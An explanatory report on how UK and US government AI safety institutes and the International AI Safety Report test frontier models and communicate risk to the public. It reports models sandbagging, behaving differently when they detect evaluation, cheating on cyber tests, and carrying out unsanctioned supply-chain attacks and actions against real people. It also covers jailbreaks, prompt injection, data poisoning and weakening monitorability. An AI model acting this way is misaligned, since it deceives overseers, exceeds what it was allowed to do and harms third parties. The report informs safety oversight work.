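# How government AI safety institutes inform the public about AI risk and the state of alignment

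## What are government AI safety institutes, and whom do they inform?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. Their official names vary, and some no longer contain the word "safety", but they do broadly similar work. Their technical staff test the newest AI models, often before release, and report what they find, though it is less settled whom they report to.

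### Origins

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced it in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November the government made the Taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission is accordingly to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

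This aim is narrower than it may sound, because a body can minimise surprise by learning things early and passing them on, without preventing anything. The department gave three reasons for the state to do this work. Companies researched the safety of their own models, but to no common standard. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside those companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those that bear on weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would therefore test AI systems, do basic safety research, and share information among companies, governments, academics and the public.

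### The basic terms

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 no longer counts as one. The department acknowledged that people dispute the term. It also allowed the institute to cover narrow systems, which are built for a single task, if they could do enough harm.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testing whether a model can find a security hole in a bank's software when asked measures its capability, but does not establish whether it tends to look for one without being asked. Under the department's definition, an evaluation is not "a pass/fail test" and sets no conditions for release.

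Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, for example by having it write malicious code or explain how to make a chemical weapon. Testers try to judge how much easier the model makes such harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which can happen without a malicious person. Evaluations for this risk test whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself to other computers, or adapt when people try to intervene.

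The distinction between safeguards and alignment causes the most trouble. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as filters and trained refusals. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. If a burglar asks a model how to disable a particular make of alarm and the model refuses, that is evidence that its safeguards work. But the same model, set to tidy a company's accounts overnight, might come across a file it cannot open and use an administrator's password it found elsewhere. Nobody asked for that or wanted it, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier refusal. Conversely, a model that never strays from its instructions but has no safeguards would help the burglar.

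Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now named, separates safeguards from alignment when it describes its research. It lists safeguards under the prevention of misuse, and alignment under how reliably AI systems behave as intended. A third field, control, concerns how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned. Government publicity has been less careful with the distinction. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's December 2025 press release for the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, describes safeguards as protections that make sure "AI behaves as intended", which is nearly the institute's wording for alignment. The release also reported that testers now needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a general way round a model's safety rules. A reader could easily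 mistake this progress against attackers for progress on what the model does of its own accord.

### The institutes and their network

Japan set up its institute in February 2024, after the UK and the US. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest that treats these three institutes as a "first wave" of government-run bodies that recruit technical experts, focus on safety and have very little regulatory authority. Canada and Singapore also set up institutes in 2024. The European Union's AI Office does similar technical work, but *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that it is primarily a regulator. It can demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

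Governments announced an international network at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The original list of members had ten countries and the EU. Membership has changed slightly since, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

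Both of the original institutes changed their names in 2025. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, though its founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among its early testing priorities.

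On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, and became industry's main point of contact in Washington. It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order in September. The order directed federal departments to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The body's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its earlier assessments still carry the name CAISI.

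AISI is much larger than CAISI. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would pass from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister.

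### What the institutes cannot do

AISI cannot license a model, ban one or delay its release. Its founding paper says that the institute is "not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system as safe. The department also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do. So the release of a model that AISI has tested does not mean that AISI approved it.

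The institute also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI disclosed in a September 2026 letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. There were reports that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan added, in remarks reported in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

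American testing is voluntary as well. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that companies often provide versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. An executive order in June asked companies to offer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The White House has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

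In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's expertise but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap seems the most serious, because an institute could test a model thoroughly, find it dangerous, and still be able to do nothing except tell someone. The committee wants a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government has proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

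### Four audiences

If most of what an institute can do is inform people, it matters who those people are and what they can do with the information. France's institute, INESIA, has advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. Safety institutes have at least four audiences, and the answers to these questions differ for each.

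Ministers have to decide how much risk a country should accept and what to do about the rest, including whether to legislate, what to ask of companies, and how urgently to prepare hospitals or power networks for attack. They need a judgement in time to act on it, with some indication of how firm it is. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the parliamentary committee's scheme, in which ministers would likewise choose the limits, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce them.

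Legislators decide whether to grant such powers and whether ministers are using them well, so they need enough of the underlying evidence to check a minister's summary of it. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, but people everywhere use them, so a government that cannot test a model itself must decide whether to rely on someone else's results. It needs to know how the testers worked, and it may also want to know whose interests they serve. CAISI's mandate, for example, includes representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

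Members of the public make more varied decisions, such as whether to give an AI agent access to their email or bank account, how worried to be about AI, and which politicians to believe about it. Few will read a technical report, so they probably need a plain account of what testers know and do not know, from a source they have reason to trust.

The institutes' founding documents give some of these audiences more weight than others. In the 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology twice listed the intended recipients of the British institute's findings, and both times the public came last, after policymakers, companies and international partners. The department promised to share findings "appropriately", which leaves a lot of discretion. AISI's current statement of purpose is narrower and names governments as the audience. The institute exists "to inform governments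 so they can keep the public safe". The February 2025 announcement likewise spoke of evidence that would help policymakers, and mentioned boosting the public's confidence in AI. Public understanding appears as an aim in its own right in the December 2025 press release for the Trends Report, published when the institute was two years old.

The American centre has at most an implicit mandate to inform the public. NIST lists six tasks for the centre, including voluntary standards, agreements with developers and tests for national-security risks, and none of them is to do this. In announcing the May 2026 agreements, it promised a clear understanding of AI capabilities "in government". The centre did publish assessments of particular models, but more out of habit than duty. The Associated Press reported that in August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports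 public.

A message written for one audience usually reaches others too. In November 2026 AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. On 30 November Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and called for an agreement among the G20 governments in 2027. One of the principles he proposed, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, was that "governments and the public are told about the risks". The Straits Times in Singapore soon quoted several of the institute's sentences in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

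## How do the institutes publish what they find?

For its first two years, the British institute, AISI, told the public fairly little about its test results. It shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its December 2025 summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had tested more than 30 models. It has published a good deal since, but both it and its American counterpart almost certainly still know much more than they have made public.

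### The channels

Institutes give private briefings to ministers and officials, to the company whose model they tested, and sometimes to other governments. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings are used in day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. Briefings can include details that would be unsafe to publish. If testers have found a way around a model's safety rules, for example, the company needs the working attack to fix the weakness, but publishing it would put others at risk. However, outsiders cannot check what the institute told a minister, or whether a company acted on what it heard.

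Much of the American centre's work also stays private. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from several agencies taking part. CAISI appears to have published only a small fraction of the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026. Its parent agency runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that work on AI measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency has not released records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

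The institutes publish some of their findings in public reports that each cover a single named model. In late 2024, AISI and the American institute jointly published two of these, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, after testing both models before release. In spring 2026, AISI published its own evaluations of the ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to carry out cyber-attacks.

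Institutes also contribute to system cards, the public documents in which companies describe a new model and the tests it has undergone. Because the company publishes the card, it makes the final decision about how much of the institute's work to include. A reader who finds only a brief mention of government testing cannot tell how much the institute wrote.

The busiest public channel is AISI's blog, which carried about 40 posts between February and October 2026. Some posts report test results. Others are written mainly for evaluators, such as the announcement of a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough. The main source for general readers is a periodic public report. AISI has produced one so far, the Frontier AI Trends Report.

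### What the institutes leave out

An appendix to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists much of what the institute left out. AISI did not label models or companies, because it wanted to show broad trends rather than compare products. It also withheld details of its most dangerous test tasks to prevent misuse.

AISI probably also leaves out the names because it depends on companies for access, and a company might be less willing to share its next model if a government report had ranked its last one worst. AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety rules), while others took specialists many hours to break, but without the names readers can't tell which are which. That information would help a hospital choose a chatbot or an MP decide which company to question.

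Institutes also withhold test questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes PortBench, a software test in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, but CAISI has not released the test. If developers could see the tasks, their models might learn the answers in training, and a high score would then be weak evidence of ability.

Omitted company secrets are harder to detect, since an institute has no reason to mention leaving them out. Institutes can clearly learn some secrets. AISI, for example, sometimes tests models before release, or with different safeguards from those on the public version.

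### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published the report on 18 December 2025. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and many of its charts show the best score that any model had reached by a given date. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stressed that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations, and AISI asked readers not to treat it as a forecast. These were its main results, all of them findings of 2025:

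| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Software tasks that would take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
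| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time to find a general way round a model's rules on biological misuse | 10 minutes (first model) | Over 7 hours (model released six months later) |

The biology figure is relative to the experts' score. They got only 38% on these questions, which AISI had designed to be difficult, so a model that beat them by 60% got about 61% right. AISI also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used AI than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The chance of success rose by less than the odds did, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have.

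AISI estimated that the length of cyber-attack tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the doubling time could have been shorter. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete a cyber task that normally requires ten years' experience. But models still struggled to carry out a whole series of steps in a simulated network. AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one such simulation, and success rates were low on the second and third.

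The figures in the last row of the table come from testers who posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the first model, because a publicly known trick still worked. The second model required a new attack, which took more than seven hours to develop, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two attacks performed about equally well, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The test measured only whether a model complied with harmful requests, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

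AISI also tested for two abilities that could help a model escape human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The 60% in the table comes from 11 of the institute's 20 tasks, which were simplified versions of tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

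The other ability is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to appear less capable. Some models could do this when testers told them to. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests to check whether models also did it unprompted. It found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The monitor could only detect sandbagging that a model revealed in writing, and AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways it could not detect.

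The report contains little about alignment itself. AISI addressed the subject more directly in the shorter summary, calling alignment "an open and urgent research question" and writing that keeping control of more capable systems might depend on solving it.

### What later tests found

The department announced that the Trends Report was becoming a regular publication, and AISI wrote that it aimed to produce regular editions. No second edition had appeared by early December 2026, and AISI's website still linked to the first. AISI has instead published its later findings one at a time, and several of them differ from what it reported in 2025.

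Progress on cyber-attacks has sped up. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that by July four publicly released models had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. The 2025 report had given readers little reason to expect this so soon. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

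The results on safeguards have also become dated. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 2025 report measured the strength of safeguards in hours of expert effort, which is less useful once software can do some of the experts' work.

The finding that has changed most is about what models do without being asked. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people will install. During one of the institute's tests, AI agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The 2025 report's relatively reassuring passages on spontaneous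 behaviour are therefore out of date.

On 2 December 2026 AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report that was much blunter than anything in the Trends Report. It states that "Alignment is not solved". Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

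### One report, several stories

Most people who heard about the Trends Report probably never opened it and relied on someone else's account. AISI began its executive summary with the rise in capabilities and then turned to safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began its press release with the improvement in safeguards, adding that "huge strides are being made", and left the rise in cyber and biology skills until further down. It also mentioned that every system remained vulnerable and, near the end, that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks.

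The department also changed some of the substance. AISI had compared two unnamed systems on biological misuse, which it called one of the most heavily defended areas. The department left out biology and described the 40-fold rise as a change "between model generations". Because AISI did not name the systems, outsiders cannot tell whether one company strengthened its safeguards or a careful company released its model six months after a careless one. The second explanation is quite possible, because AISI shows elsewhere in the report that two recent models from different providers took very different amounts of time to break.

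The press release contained a similar error about autonomy. AISI had written that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to sandbag or self-replicate spontaneously, but the press release said that no models in its tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". This covers every kind of behaviour rather than two, and it presents a failure to detect something as a finding that it was absent. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that some models had noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently, which may have been harmless but was not something they had been told to do.

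The factsheet contains no test results. In it, the UK government described AISI's work as "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI and said it was publishing the report to improve public understanding and build trust. Those aims can conflict, since a finding that improves understanding may well reduce trust.

Press coverage drew on different parts of this material. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* stayed close to the press release. The magazine attributed the phrase "huge strides" to AISI, although it came from the department. It also reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen "across multiple model generations". A comparison of two systems thus became a trend between generations, and then a trend across several generations, all on the same day.

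Eight days later, the website of BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, published an article with the opposite message. Werner (2025), in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, drew on AISI's statements that safeguards were uneven and that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system. The article was more careful than the press release about biology, noting that weaknesses remained, particularly outside such heavily defended areas. Its headline goes beyond the evidence, because AISI never measured capabilities and safeguards on a common scale and so could not have found that one was advancing faster. AISI's best-known figures aren't comparable either, and if taken literally they would suggest the reverse, since the time needed to break a model rose 40-fold in six months while the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled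 in eight.

*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, is about sandbagging, though AISI had seen models sandbag only when prompted.

AISI had more or less predicted the disagreement over safeguards, noting in the report that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures. Computer Weekly's headline is fair for a few well-defended models, and Werner's for open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to remove, but neither describes the whole field. By the following autumn, though, AISI's own account was closer to Werner's. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It also set out which new practices developers most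 urgently needed, a kind of advice the Trends Report had avoided, but added that AISI did not seek to impose requirements.

### The American centre's reports

Unlike the Trends Report, CAISI's reports usually assess one model at a time, naming it and giving its scores. Most of the models it has publicly assessed since 2025 have been Chinese. The first of these reports, on models from the company DeepSeek, came out in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI" and noted that President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations that July.

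In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The centre tested the model's skills, counted its downloads and measured its censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, and with 7% in English. CAISI calls this measure a "CCP alignment score", though it concerns the model's political answers, not alignment in the technical sense.

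The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 21 pages long and much more technical. CAISI judged the model "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. It refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing ways to exploit software flaws, where the purpose was less obvious. CAISI also explained its test setup, noting, for example, that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and that Z.ai's online service might give different results. A company deciding whether to use the model could learn more from this assessment than from the Trends Report, which has no information about particular products.

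CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month. The model completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which led them to conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber skill had a wider margin of error than those for other models because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

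These reports also name American models and give their scores, but mainly for comparison. On one test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. The focus on Chinese models follows partly from the centre's mandate, which NIST describes as including assessments of "adversary" systems and of possible backdoors in them. Another reason may be that CAISI can download open-weight models without asking anyone, whereas it tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. The public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models in some detail, but most of the centre's work on unreleased American models stays private.

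These four assessments cover capabilities, security, safeguards, censorship and adoption, but not alignment. This fits the centre's mandate to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. The centre's research blog has published an article on models that cheat in evaluations, which is closer to alignment. AISI, by contrast, has published alignment tests of named models since November 2025.

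### Other institutes

Several other members of the international network publish more about testing methods than about test results. Japan's institute published guides in 2024 to evaluating AI systems and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses). The guides are public, but they are best suited to companies that build or use AI, and they do not report how any particular model behaves.

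Institutes in the network do some of their work jointly. In July 2025 AISI described an exercise in which institutes from several countries tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-security threats, to improve the testing methods. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on evaluation and to share research findings, which will help both governments even if neither publishes the results. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, is a better source for readers in these countries who want a general account of the evidence.

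The EU's AI Office is a regulator, so it can demand documents that AISI has to ask for, but the AI Act also requires it to protect the trade secrets they contain. Stronger powers would give an institute more information to report, but would not by themselves increase how much it publishes.

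## How do many governments agree on one account of AI risk?

The International AI Safety Report surveys published research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well anyone can manage those risks. About 30 governments support it, but they have not formally agreed on its contents. They agreed that a group of scientists should write it, and they comment on the drafts, but the scientists decide what to publish.

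### Who writes it and who decides the wording

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support an independent international report on frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The UK technology secretary sent a copy to a committee of MPs and described it as the first international effort "to agree on the state of science" on advanced AI (Kyle, 2025). The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi.

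According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people wrote this second edition, and over 100 experts contributed in some way. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of each part. The writers then send a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, which assesses their products. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer can insist on a change.

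Governments take part by nominating members of the panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries had a nominee, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Not all the nominees are independent scientists. According to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the nominees in July 2025 included professors chosen by Brazil and China, France's national coordinator for AI, a Sony executive chosen by Japan, and the chief scientific adviser of the British department then responsible for AISI. Nominees also agree to promote the findings at home. Australia's industry department, for example, has one of the shorter updates on its website and names the Australian panel member.

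Under the rules for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. If panel members cannot agree, the chair decides. Members who still object, including governments' nominees, may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix but cannot remove text. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for 2026, in which the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had full discretion over the content. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any government that supported the work.

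This makes some of the publicity a little misleading. In its press release for the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report called the report "backed by" the panel. A reader could easily take that to mean that 29 governments had endorsed the findings.

Britain has more influence than other countries, though mainly over the process. Nine staff from AISI and five from Mila, a Montreal research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, served as the secretariat for the 2026 edition. Under the original rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint and coordinates the edits after the panel has commented. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term home for the report. Some of the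 report's evidence also comes from AISI, including a chart of how well models performed on self-replication tasks, so agreement between the report and AISI is not always independent confirmation.

### What the writers found about safety methods

Bengio and colleagues call current techniques for managing AI risk "improving but insufficient", and write that it is unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems. They use "safeguards" more broadly than AISI does, to cover measures against malfunctions as well as misuse, so they are also unsure whether models will behave as intended when nobody is trying to misuse them.

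On alignment, they write that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, and that existing lines of research may not be enough as systems improve. They mention early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback developers use to train them. In one experiment, training a model with feedback on its answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making its answers more accurate.

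Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

In November 2025, the team published more detailed evidence in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the second of two short updates between the full editions. It covered prompt injection attacks, in which someone gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Developers' own figures showed that these attacks were succeeding less often over time, but skilled attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%, so a company could truthfully report that its model resisted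 93% of attacks even though an attacker with ten attempts would get through about half the time.

The update also covered weaknesses that arise in training. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave when given particular prompts. After researchers trained models further to write insecure code, the models also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

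Every method has flaws, so developers combine several, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring after release. This approach is known as defence-in-depth, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to give much stronger protection than any single method. The gain depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. The extra layers add almost no protection if the same trick defeats all of them.

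### The evaluation gap

Much of what anyone knows about a new model comes from tests before its release, but performance in these tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and give several reasons for it.

Some tests do not measure what they appear to. In a multiple-choice exam, for instance, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut and score higher than its understanding deserves. Even a sound test may miss what happens when people use the model. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests. Testers also cannot anticipate everything users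 will try. Researchers have got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Test scores often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than test tasks, but they can also understate how dangerous it is. By early 2026 it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in how they were scored. In experiments, some models had also deliberately done worse when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A cautious minister might therefore discount a high score for usefulness, but shouldn't take much comfort from a low score for dangerous abilities.

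The same problem affects most results that AISI and CAISI publish, since these also come from tests. This is one reason the two institutes attach so many conditions to their findings.

### How the writers handle disagreement

Experts disagree more about loss of control than about almost anything else in the report. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible, arguing either that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. They conclude that loss of control is a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity.

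The passage seems fair to both sides, and it gives readers some idea of what evidence would change the experts' minds. But "some" and "others" could mean an even split or a large majority with a few dissenters, and the passage gives no probability for either view. For the pace of AI progress, the writers presented four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. This is more useful because a government can prepare for several scenarios without knowing which experts are right.

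The executive summary, the part ministers are most likely to read, also leaves out experts' disagreement about loss of control. It defines loss of control, states that current systems lack the abilities to cause it, and turns to the problems with testing, without mentioning extinction. A few lines later, it does report that economists disagree about jobs.

The publicity lost some detail too. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that systems could complete some tasks that would take "multiple hours", but it left out the word "reliably". Both statements can be true, because a model may sometimes finish a task that it usually fails.

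### How the climate panel does it

When the UK government announced the rules for the first report in February 2024, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The AI report's process omits the best-known part of the IPCC's procedure, in which government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, at the end of each assessment. Scientists take part in that step to keep the summary consistent with the underlying chapters.

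The AI report is much quicker to produce than the climate panel's assessments. The panel's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, although the approval sessions took up only a small part of that time. Bengio's team published its interim report six months after the Bletchley summit, then two full editions and two updates over the next 21 months. Climate findings usually remain useful for years, but an eight-year-old account of AI would predate ChatGPT.

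The comparison is less one-sided on clarity. Delegates who must all accept a sentence may weaken it until nobody objects. The AI report's writers do not have to bargain, which probably made it easier for them to call current techniques insufficient. But line-by-line approval forces governments to read the summary closely and argue about what each word means. A government can support the 220-page AI report without any senior official having read it.

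The climate panel clearly has more authority. A government that has approved a sentence about climate change will find it awkward to dispute the science later, whereas one that only nominated someone to comment on the AI report can correctly say that it never agreed to the text.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate option for a separate AI panel at the United Nations. An advisory council could change the wording of a report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. This would prevent a single government from blocking a sentence, which a consensus rule allows. The initiative aimed to win political support with this arrangement, but a large enough majority could overrule the scientists and remove an accurate but unwelcome finding.

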